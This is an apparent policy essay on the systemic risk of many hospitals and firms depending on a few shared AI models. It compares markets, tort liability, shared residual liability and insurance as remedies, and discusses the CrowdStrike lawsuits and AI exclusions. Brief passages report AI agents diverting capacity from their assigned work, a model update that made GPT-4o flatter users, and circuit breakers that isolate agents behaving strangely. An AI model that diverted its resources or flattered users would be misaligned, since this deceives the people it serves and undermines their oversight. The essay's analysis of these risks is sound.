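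The paper's reassuring results come from its choice of numbers. Pinter asked four AI models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to suggest plausible values for an imagined population of 10,000 software firms over one year, and asked each model three times. Each of the 12 sets of central answers produces a single outcome. Across the sets, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly chance of a disaster that destroys at least 5% of output is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Feedback from the shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

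These are AI models' guesses about how often AI misbehaves, and Pinter notes that low diversion is largely an assumption of the exercise. The same models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of disaster is about 68% and 83%. Pinter also built a combination of values from within a single response's ranges, and it produces three outcomes. The exercise leaves open whether markets have the problem under control, but it identifies the measurements that would settle the question, above all how much capacity agents really divert and how dangerous that is to others.

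### What firms already do

Many firms are cautious without anyone forcing them. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. They also write that most developers of AI applications keep a second provider's model ready.

Deployers that share a provider don't all use the same model. In a16z's survey, 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2 or its Pro version, and many still ran older models because those worked well enough. A fault in one model would have left many users of the other models unaffected, although a fault in OpenAI's servers could have affected them all.

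Once somebody notices a fault, repairs can also be quick. A provider runs its model on its own or rented computers, so one correction reaches every deployer at once. OpenAI took only a few days to reverse the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

In June 2026 an American export-control order tested these arrangements by forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, the models became unavailable on June 12 and were still unavailable on June 21. Within about ten days, three capable open models that could replace them had appeared, which suggests that substitutes arrive quickly when customers want them. But a substitute that arrives a week later is little help to a hospital that needs one within the hour, and Digital Applied also reports that most teams had never practised switching models.

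Surveys leave it unclear how many deployers could switch. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) covers a poll by Keepit, which sells backup services, of more than 300 IT managers in Europe, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested the plans every month. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, and the 32% excludes firms that test every quarter. According to IT-Online, 41% had significantly changed their approach to disaster recovery because of AI.

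In a survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, 47% of firms said at least one key function would stop working properly if they lost their main AI vendor. Another 27% relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations, and only 20% expected to lose just efficiency. Keeping a second provider may also be getting harder, since a16z's survey found that the cost of switching is rising. Neither survey shows how many firms have run their work on a second provider's model and checked the results, which would settle this part of the argument.

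### Resilience as a competitive advantage

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, argues that handling AI accidents well can give a firm a commercial advantage. Jackson expects these accidents to become routine, so a firm's success over time depends on the benefit it gets from AI minus the cost of its accidents. A firm that adopts AI later but handles accidents better can therefore overtake the early leader. In Jackson's illustration, accidents cost the follower 5% less than they cost the leader. If the leader's benefits slightly exceed its accident costs, the follower eventually passes it. If they fall slightly short, the leader's losses grow while the follower makes a small gain.

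The illustration depends on costs being close to benefits. Suppose AI is worth $100 million a year to each firm, and the follower starts three years late but has 5% lower accident costs. If accidents cost the leader $90 million a year, it nets $10 million a year and the follower nets $14.5 million, so the follower's total gains overtake the leader's in under ten years. If accidents cost the leader $10 million a year, it nets $90 million and the follower nets $90.5 million, so overtaking takes more than 500 years. The market therefore rewards resilience strongly only where AI accidents are already very expensive.

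The advantage also shrinks as rivals catch up, like the hospital's windfall. Jackson acknowledges the problem that Kunreuther and Heal found among airlines, where a firm's precautions lose value if others neglect theirs, and suggests that firms coordinate or that governments lead. This concession considerably narrows the argument that firms will mostly prepare without such help.

### The cost of duplication and of bad rules

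Those who trust private incentives also argue that forcing firms to prepare can cost more than it saves. If the chance of failure were 0.4% a year, a hospital's backup would cost $150,000 a year and prevent $120,000 in expected losses, including losses to people outside the hospital. A rule requiring all 100 hospitals to buy one would then waste $3 million a year. Nobody knows the true chance, and a regulator can misjudge it as easily as a hospital can.

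A rule can also recreate the shared dependence it was meant to reduce. If hospitals can comply by naming any second provider, they may all name the same one, which could then be overloaded in an emergency. Jackson notes that manual fallbacks are less efficient and cost money to maintain alongside the AI. A firm that must pay for them has less to spend on preventing failures.

In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare if it applies only to the industry with heavy diversion. Applied only to the other industry, it lowers welfare by discouraging the investment that was drawing the first industry's agents back to useful work. Charging both industries equally still helps, but less than charging only the first. Pinter warns that setting a different rate for each industry would require precise measurements of the model's quantities, and so far the only estimates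 come from AI models.

Government action can even cause a shared failure, as export controls did in June 2026. The government has since lifted the controls, according to *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), a blog post from the data-centre company Equinix. The post concludes that a firm with a single AI provider now faces political as well as technical risk, and advises firms to plan for a model suddenly becoming unavailable in one country.

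## The view that liability should set the price

Liability avoids some of these difficulties, because a court assesses the damage after a failure and no regulator has to choose the precautions in advance. Firms that expect to pay damages choose their own precautions. If each hospital had to compensate its patients, their families and their employers, a failure would cost it $30 million instead of $10 million. A backup would then be worth $300,000 a year to the hospital, which would buy one at $150,000.

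Most supporters want the provider to pay, since it controls the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that advanced AI imposes risks on other people and that liability deals with this directly. Tort law lets people sue over harm even when they have no contract with whoever caused it.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

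Under negligence, a victim must show that the provider took less care than a reasonable firm would have. Under strict liability, the provider pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay if its product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The victim must show the defect but, under European law, does not have to show carelessness.

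When one fault harms thousands of people, they all need the same evidence. A patient who lost $5,000 won't pay experts to review a provider's testing records, but thousands of patients can share the cost in a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone harmed. A negligence case may then depend on one question, such as whether the provider tested an update properly, in which case the provider owes either everyone or nobody.

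The rules also affect the model's price differently. Under negligence, a careful provider owes nothing, so patients bear the remaining risk and the fee hospitals pay doesn't reflect it. Under strict liability, the fee includes the cost of that risk, and a hospital that gains little from the model may choose not to use it.

American courts already apply strict liability to blasting and keeping wild animals. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants them to extend it to developing frontier models, the most capable AI models. The comparison fits an outage poorly because courts reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that stay dangerous even when people are careful, and drafting discharge letters is neither uncommon nor especially dangerous.

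A model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), avoids this problem by listing the harms it covers. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or for a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Lost hospital income is not property damage, so a claim over the hospitals' bad week would depend on the number of casualties or on whether 100 hospitals count as critical infrastructure.

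### A provider that cannot pay

Suppose the law makes the provider pay for all the harm a failure causes. A failure of the hospitals' shared model would do $3 billion of harm, so at a 1% chance a year the expected harm is $30 million a year. But the provider can lose only the $1 billion it owns, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If better testing would prevent the failure for $20 million a year, society would gain $10 million a year from it, but the provider would lose $10 million a year and so doesn't do the testing.

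Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. The threat of damages deters such a firm too little. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that no AI firm could cover the damages from a large enough disaster. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion.

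Negligence can work better than strict liability against a firm with too little money to pay full damages, as long as courts can see what the firm did. Suppose a cheaper set of tests costs $8 million a year and halves the chance of failure. Under strict liability, the tests would cut the provider's expected payments from $10 million to $5 million, saving less than they cost. Under negligence, a provider that runs them has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. It saves the whole $10 million, so it runs the tests. Its victims then get no compensation for the failures that still happen.

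Making the hospitals liable would divide the damages among defendants who are more likely to be able to pay, since each would owe $20 million to its own patients and other third parties. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a US Senate bill from Durbin and Hawley, would let a victim hold the deployer, here the hospital, liable in place of an insolvent developer. A hospital would then have a reason to check its provider's finances as well as its model.

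Google could pay $3 billion and stay in business. In an ordinary outage, contracts and the law on financial losses are likely to reduce what a provider pays long before bankruptcy does.

### The lawsuits over the CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers at many of its customers. The resulting lawsuits raise questions that would also arise after an AI outage, though the fault had nothing to do with AI.

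Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights because of the CrowdStrike outage. Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that Delta put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at under $10 million. The gap comes largely from a clause in their June 2022 contract that limits what CrowdStrike owes, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

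Such caps can remove most of a supplier's incentive. If each hospital's contract limits the provider's liability to $100,000, a failure costs the provider $10 million in claims from hospitals, or $100,000 a year on average. Those claims alone would not justify spending even $200,000 a year on extra testing.

A liability cap can still make sense between two businesses. The hospital may pay a lower fee in return, as in Tsoy's model, and it keeps a reason to prepare, whereas if it were sure of full compensation it wouldn't buy even a $75,000 backup. But patients never agreed to the cap and get no discount for it.

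Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed but dismissed others, including product liability. Press reports differ on whether the fraud claim survived. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* says a narrowed version can proceed, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists it among the dismissed claims. The gross negligence claim matters because many American courts refuse to enforce a liability cap that protects a grossly negligent supplier. Even so, according to Transportation Today, the ruling suggests that the contract will limit any damages.

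The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage when CrowdStrike filed its last annual report in March 2026. According to the report's legal notes, *Commitments and Contingencies*, the outage and related matters had cost the company about $178 million over two financial years, after insurance. It had offered some customers small settlements, which its insurers cover in full.

People without a contract face a different obstacle, because American and British courts usually don't award them damages for purely financial losses. Otherwise, one mistake could lead to endless claims. When a hospital stops operating, a patient's employer may lose a week of work, and the employer's customers then have to wait for their orders. If 100 hospitals stop together, these losses multiply, and nobody is liable for most of them.

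Stranded passengers sued CrowdStrike, but the court did not decide whether the company was liable for strangers' losses. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case because a federal law on airline deregulation blocks such claims, just as it would have if the passengers had sued the airlines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026. Delta's customers have had more success against Delta itself. A federal judge let them pursue some claims that the court had earlier dismissed, according to Caulder's *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (2026).

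A claimant must also prove which link in the supply chain failed. Delta says CrowdStrike sent out the update without proper testing and without trying it on a few machines first. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it turned down help. With AI the chain is longer. A patient harmed by a wrong summary might have to prove whether the fault lay with the cloud company, the model provider, the firm that built the hospital's application or the hospital. By the time of the trial, the provider may have replaced the model, and the same question may no longer produce the same answer.

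### Charging small accidents for large ones

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to solve the judgment-proof problem by making firms pay before a disaster, since a court cannot make a bankrupt firm pay for a catastrophe afterward. Courts would add punitive damages, which are damages beyond compensation, in near misses where the harm is small enough for the firm to pay for. The extra sum would stand in for the larger harm that the firm risked but could not have paid for. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness.

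Weil has mass deaths in mind, but the method also works for the hospitals. The provider expects to pay $10 million of the $30 million in harm expected each year, leaving $20 million unpaid. Suppose the same weakness in the model also causes a small failure, doing $1 million of harm, about once in ten years. If the court adds $200 million in punitive damages for each small failure, the provider expects to pay another $20 million a year, and the $20 million of testing becomes worth buying.

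The method depends on the small and large failures having the same remedy. Suppose the provider could prevent the small ones alone for $5 million a year. It would do so and still expect to pay $10 million for the large failure, because the $15 million total is cheaper than the full testing. The large risk would stay the same, and the warnings would disappear. In an online comment, Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective way to reduce the small harm also reduces the large one.

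Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened. If they put that chance at 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the extra damages would fall from $200 million to $20 million. Even $20 million would be twenty times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional.

### Making rivals cover the shortfall

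Friedman proposes shared residual liability for frontier AI firms. Each firm's own liability would stay the same, but if a firm caused more damage than it could pay for, the other firms in the industry would together cover the excess. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement, and Friedman takes the idea from state funds in which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

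Suppose four rivals share the shortfall equally. When the hospitals' model fails, the provider loses its $1 billion and each rival pays $500 million, so the victims receive the full $3 billion. But the provider still expects to lose only $10 million a year, so it still rejects the $20 million of testing.

The rivals' incentives do change, because each now expects to pay $5 million a year for a fault in someone else's model. Together they would gain from spending up to $20 million a year to prevent it. If each rival put $3 million towards the testing and the provider paid the remaining $8 million, all five firms would be $2 million a year better off.

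Friedman expects firms to make deals like this, along with agreements on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests exempting them from competition law so that they can. But each rival would prefer the other three to pay, and none can easily see how well the provider tests. A rival might also welcome the failure, because with so few large providers, a competitor's collapse could bring it customers worth more than the $500 million it would have to pay.

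The proposal tries to reward each firm for its own safety by making riskier firms pay a larger share of other firms' shortfalls. But the suggested formula uses computing power, model size and revenue. Better testing changes none of these, so a provider that did the $20 million of testing would owe its rivals' victims as much as before.

Friedman's main protection against moral hazard is that rivals pay nothing until the failing firm has run out of money. This keeps the firm's incentive from weakening but doesn't strengthen it. The rivals' payments could instead be loans that the failing firm must repay. That could restore its incentive if it survives and earns enough to repay them, but a firm with those future profits was already worth more than $1 billion.

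The arrangement would fail if several providers shared a fault. If one attack defeated all five firms' models in the same week, the rivals would be defendants too and might have no money left to compensate anyone else's victims. The plan also depends on ordinary liability. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely find AI firms liable, firms have little reason to fear the rest of the plan. If contracts limit what a provider owes for an outage, there would be no shortfall for its rivals to cover.

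### The law in December 2026

*Directive 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's product liability rules, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even when the manufacturer was not at fault. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if another company built the model.

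Several of its provisions matter when one fault harms many people. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. The new one allows no limit on what a victim can recover, whether in a contract or in national law. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that either is likely.

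The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally, so the hospitals could recover none of their $1 billion. If injuries to patients made up half of the $2 billion outside loss, the directive would cover at most $1 billion of the $3 billion total, and only if a model that stops working counts as defective. A model that leaves drug allergies out of patient summaries fits the definition of defective much better.

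The European Commission also proposed broader AI liability rules in 2022, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough.

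No US federal law specifies who must pay after an AI disaster, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The AI LEAD Act would go furthest towards covering outages. It would let individuals, groups of victims and state attorneys general sue over defective AI systems, and void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to a deployer. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also void contracts that make others bear a frontier developer's liability, but it exempts deployers entirely, so hospitals that use AI would gain no new reason to buy backups.

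Two newer federal proposals concern AI agents that do damage rather than models that stop working. One is a bill that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The other, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

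*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had passed House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote. Democrats won both chambers in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing liability legislation for January.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither makes a provider pay for an outage. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm.

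### Objections and replies

Critics say that courts are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Nearly 17 months after Delta sued, the two sides were still gathering evidence. Supporters reply that firms respond to the payments they expect, so a late payment can still deter. If a provider discounts future costs by 8% a year, a six-year delay in payment weakens its incentive to invest in resilience by about 37%. Doubt about the outcome can weaken it much more. If the hospitals and patients had a one-in-four chance of winning, the provider's expected payments would fall from $10 million a year to $2.5 million.

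Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, to whom Weil was replying, would give liability a smaller role. They see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Friedman answers the complaint that liability is slow by pointing out that regulators are slow too, and that AI firms know more about their own systems than regulators do.

Liability could also discourage firms from using AI. A provider that could pay for all the harm would pass on the cost, adding about $300,000 to each hospital's yearly fee. The hospital would get back an average of $100,000 of that as compensation, leaving a net increase of $200,000. A hospital that gained only $150,000 a year from the model would give it up. That is the right result if nobody else benefits, but the wrong one if the model also gives patients $400,000 a year of better care that the hospital cannot charge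 for, since liability makes the provider pay for harm to outsiders but does not reward it for benefits to them.

According to PYMNTS, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish how the tools work. This would make AI cheaper to sell to hospitals, but it would leave doctors liable and give developers less reason to prevent faults that only developers can fix. Supporters of liability reply that other manufacturers already pay for the harm their products do. Clear rules might even speed up adoption, since many business leaders say fear of errors has slowed them down.

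The effect on competition depends on whether the law deals with firms that can't pay. If it doesn't, liability favours firms with fewer assets. In the hospital example, a provider with $1 billion expects to pay $10 million a year, while a richer rival with the same model expects to pay $30 million and has to charge more. A large company could also put its riskiest products in a small subsidiary. If the law requires proof that a firm can pay, or makes deployers answer for insolvent developers as the AI LEAD Act would, smaller providers lose customers to larger ones. Victims are then more likely to be compensated, but more hospitals end up using the same few models, so a single fault does more damage.

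## The view that insurers can price the risk

Insurance could address two weaknesses of liability. A large insurer can pay damages that would bankrupt a provider. It also charges a premium every year, so a firm starts paying for a risk long before a court could make it pay for an accident. If taking a precaution lowers the premium, the firm benefits at once. Some insurers, brokers and legal scholars therefore want to rely on insurance for much of the risk control that others would leave to courts or regulators.

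### How a premium rewards care

Insurers have financial reasons to make clients safer. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains that lower risk allows lower premiums, which attract customers, and that after an insurer sells a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Cyber insurers already send applicants a long questionnaire about their safeguards and charge less to those with good ones. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends the same approach for AI.

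Trout and colleagues describe how well this worked in anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums for anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims records to find out what was harming patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia killed about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s and one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many observers credit the project with much of the fall. But anaesthetic accidents happened one at a time and often enough to study, which is not true of a failure that stops 100 hospitals in the same week.

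### The price of covering a shared failure

Suppose one insurer covers the 100 hospitals' own losses of $10 million each, and must be able to pay for the worst year in 200. Premiums cover the average year, and the insurer's owners put up the rest. Because they could lose that money, they want a return of 8% a year on it. Leaving out running costs, the total premium is

average loss + 8% × (1-in-200-year loss − average loss).

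| | 100 unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Owners' money at risk | $30 million | $990 million |
| Yearly return on that money | $2.4 million | $79.2 million |
| Premium per hospital | $124,000 | $892,000 |

An insurer needs enough money to cover four failures if the models are unrelated, but all 100 if the model is shared, and the premium is then almost nine times the expected loss. Insurers call the cause accumulation risk, the risk that one event triggers claims on many policies at once.

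The high premium also gives hospitals a strong incentive to buy backups. A hospital whose backup always works never claims, so the insurer can hold $10 million less and waive the $892,000 premium. The backup costs $150,000. Unlike the windfall from treating rivals' patients, this saving does not shrink as more hospitals buy backups. If the hospitals used unrelated models, a backup would save at most $124,000 in premiums, which is less than it costs, so no hospital would buy one for that saving alone.

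The incentive affects only hospitals that must buy insurance or want to. A hospital that is free to go uninsured still compares the $150,000 cost of a backup with its own expected loss of $100,000 and does nothing. A hospital that could not survive a $10 million loss might pay far more than $100,000 to remove the risk, but a backup is cheaper than insurance, so it has reason to buy one whether or not an insurer is involved. Insurance therefore has the most effect when a lender, a customer or the law requires it.

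The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. Such a rule could solve the judgment-proof problem. If the provider with $1 billion of assets had to insure all $3 billion of the harm, its premium would be about $268 million a year. An insurer that believed the $20 million of testing worked could waive nearly all of that premium, and the provider would run the tests.

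A requirement to insure can also lead to too much spending on resilience. Hospitals facing an $892,000 premium would each pay $500,000 for a backup that prevents only $300,000 of expected losses a year, because the backup also reduces the cost of the insurer's reserves. Those reserves exist only because of the requirement.

In practice the premium would probably be lower, because reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) use the same money to back many disasters. Suppose $1 billion backs five unrelated disasters, each with a 1% chance a year of costing $1 billion. Two would strike in the same year only about once in a thousand years, so $1 billion is still nearly always enough. The premiums for each disaster then cover a fifth of the cost of the reserve, and the hospitals' premium falls to about $252,000, still well above the price of a backup.

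### Silent cover and exclusions

Insurers already carry some of this risk through policies that cover AI losses without mentioning or pricing them. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 this "silent cover" made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, mostly under policies for cyber incidents, professional mistakes and general liability. Allen reports that in a 2025 survey of 144 people at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, many insurers could not say whether their clients used AI in ordinary business.

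Silent cover, where a policy doesn't mention a risk, is the worst arrangement for resilience. A hospital that expects its cyber policy to pay for an outage has little financial reason to buy a backup, and an insurer that hasn't considered the outage won't offer a discount for one. The hospital may also be wrong that the policy will pay. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack, under policies that didn't mention cyberattacks, before settling in January 2024.

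Insurers are now writing exclusions, clauses that rule out payment for a named kind of loss. In late 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley filed one for policies that protect company directors, professionals and trustees. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose cover just because a plaintiff claims that AI was involved.

Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, produced three narrower clauses that took effect on January 1, 2026. Under these clauses, general liability policies do not cover injuries, property damage or harms such as defamation when generative AI caused them. Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

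Insurers may file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, says it has no plans to apply the one it filed. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's clauses, did not know how many insurers had adopted them by July. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but says some insurers may hold back because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell.

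Verisk's clauses could remove the hospitals' general liability cover when an injured patient sues. They don't affect cover for a hospital's own lost income, which a business would normally insure under a cyber or business interruption policy. Insurers limit that cover too. Trout and colleagues write that insurers handle accumulation risk by excluding large outages at model providers and keeping the maximum payout low.

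Lam defends exclusions because an insurer that can't exclude one risk may refuse to cover the client at all. Trout and colleagues call exclusions a healthy correction that still leaves clients without the cover they need. Allen goes further and compares refusal of cover to regulation, since many firms treat an activity they can't insure as one they can't do. If a hospital carries on without cover, a backup is again worth $100,000 a year to it, the same as if it had no insurer.

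### How much cover is on sale

A small market now sells cover that names AI explicitly. These are some of the policies that Allen and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describe:

| Seller | Since | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 2018 | A model whose accuracy falls below an agreed level |
| AXA XL | October 2024 | Poisoned data, infringement and breaches of EU AI rules, for firms that run their own models |
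| Armilla | April 2025 | Model errors and invented answers, up to $25 million per client |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | Failures by AI agents, up to $50 million per client |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits over a firm's use of generative AI |
| CFC | June 2026 | AI losses, written into seven existing lines of insurance |

None of these is insurance against a provider's failure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies and exclusions, based on what insurers say publicly. It finds no product that covers losses spreading from one provider to the clients of many insurers. It is unclear whether a single client could claim for such a failure under AIUC's policy or an ordinary cyber policy. AXA XL's cover leaves out firms that only use another company's model, such as ChatGPT, so it would leave out our 100 hospitals.

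The limits in the table apply to each client. A $50 million limit covers one hospital's $10 million loss, but an insurer with 100 such clients on one model would owe $1 billion if they all had that loss at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

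Providers can't buy much cover either. OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a 2025 report that Allen cites. That would pay for at most a tenth of the $3 billion of harm in the hospital example. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. A captive sets money aside but brings in no outside money unless a reinsurer takes part of the risk. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the last 12 months' fees, so most of the loss stays with the customer.

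The money for larger cover exists. Trout and colleagues judge that a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, but that they could still pay for it. They put American losses from the CrowdStrike outage in that range. They expect markets to offer some cover for AI catastrophes up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond. They also think individual firms could buy cover in the billions by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate.

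The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a market will form as it did for cyber risks. Allen replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Global cyber premiums have reached only about $16 billion a year, and insurers pass half of that risk on to reinsurers.

### Why a model failure differs from a hurricane

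*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, first dated May 2026, argues that dependence on a few models is a different kind of problem from hurricanes, which insurers cover even though they also hit thousands of clients at once. A hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, and its damage rises with a measurable quantity such as wind speed. A model failure starts inside a product that all the clients have chosen, and may be no more visible than an update that makes answers worse. It has no agreed starting point and no scale of severity.

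The paper then tests provider failure against six conditions for an insurable risk. Failures are random enough, and providers' public incident reports give some evidence of how often failures happen. Clients cannot cause the failure, so the paper sees little moral hazard. But losses are not independent, the total has no obvious ceiling, and clients would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case.

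AI failures differ most from hurricanes when a model gives wrong answers. Outages are easier to measure, because providers publish when they start and end, and hours offline are a workable measure of severity. Geography may be a more important difference. A storm that hits Florida spares Japan, so a reinsurer can use the same reserve for both, but a faulty model reaches clients in both places within the hour.

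The paper also understates moral hazard. A hospital can't control whether its provider fails, but it decides whether to keep a backup, which largely determines its losses. The claim that clients won't pay is also questionable. In the hospital example, few would pay $892,000, but the same reserve costs them $252,000 each if it also covers four unrelated disasters.

According to the paper, its argument would be proved wrong if a provider's failure caused losses at many insured firms and the insurance market carried on much as before. That would mean the accumulation problem is smaller than it looks.

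### Shared data, catastrophe models and standards

The July 2026 blueprint by Trout and colleagues describes how insurers could move beyond exclusions. Trout, who led the project, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents. The blueprint discloses this interest and notes that its 37 authors don't all endorse every claim. Three of the plan's eight parts bear most directly on shared failures: pooled records of AI incidents, models of possible catastrophes, and technical standards.

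Insurers normally keep their claims records private because the records help them price risk better than rivals. Trout and colleagues argue that this makes less sense for AI, because models change so fast that old records soon become less useful. They want insurers to build a shared database and governments to require reports of severe incidents.

In a September paper, Allen proposes four measures, the first of which is an incident database. Firms would report ordinary incidents anonymously, with some legal protection, as American pilots report near misses. A new law would require firms to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

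Critics object that the technology changes faster than anyone can collect data on losses. Trout and colleagues largely agree. The length of tasks AI agents can complete alone was doubling about every four months, so they want insurers to price partly from regular tests of each client's system instead of past claims. Those tests can measure how often an agent invents an answer, but they give much less information about how often a provider goes down for a week.

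If the chance of a shared failure were 0.6% a year, each hospital's premium would be about $855,000. At 2% it would be about $984,000, only 15% more, because the premium mostly pays for the reserve, which depends on the size of the loss. But at 0.4% the failure is rarer than one year in 200, so the rule requires no reserve for it. An insurer could then sell cover for $40,000 per hospital and be unable to pay if the failure happened.

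Past records can't show which side of that line the hospitals are on, because ten years without a failure are 90% likely if the annual chance of one is 1% and 96% likely if it is 0.4%. Insurers would do better to find out how many of their clients depend on the same provider, since halving that number halves the reserve.

Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks that dependence for AI agents. They want insurers, reinsurers and hurricane-modeling firms to map it and to estimate losses from specific scenarios, such as a provider's failure. They also suggest ways to reduce the losses, including software that automatically moves work to another provider and "circuit breakers" that slow or isolate groups of agents behaving strangely, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. If a single insurer paid for this research, all of them would benefit, so they propose that the industry fund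 it together, as car insurers fund crash tests.

Standards are the third element. In 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a common condition for insurance. Trout and colleagues hope that standards for AI agents will do the same. One such standard, AIUC-1, requires an agent to pass tests every quarter, but it sets no requirements for the cloud company or model provider that the agent relies on. An insurer could therefore cover 100 hospitals whose agents are all certified but run on the same model.

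Under Allen's second measure, state insurance regulators and federal agencies would form a working group to recommend how broad the exclusions should be and map what American businesses can no longer insure. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI, excludes it or doesn't address it. Lloyd's gave its insurers a similar instruction about cyber risks in 2019.

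Allen concedes that a forced choice would produce some new exclusions, but clients would then know what their policies didn't cover. That alone would improve resilience, because a hospital that learns its policy won't pay for an outage regains its own reason to prepare for one.

### Who checks the precautions

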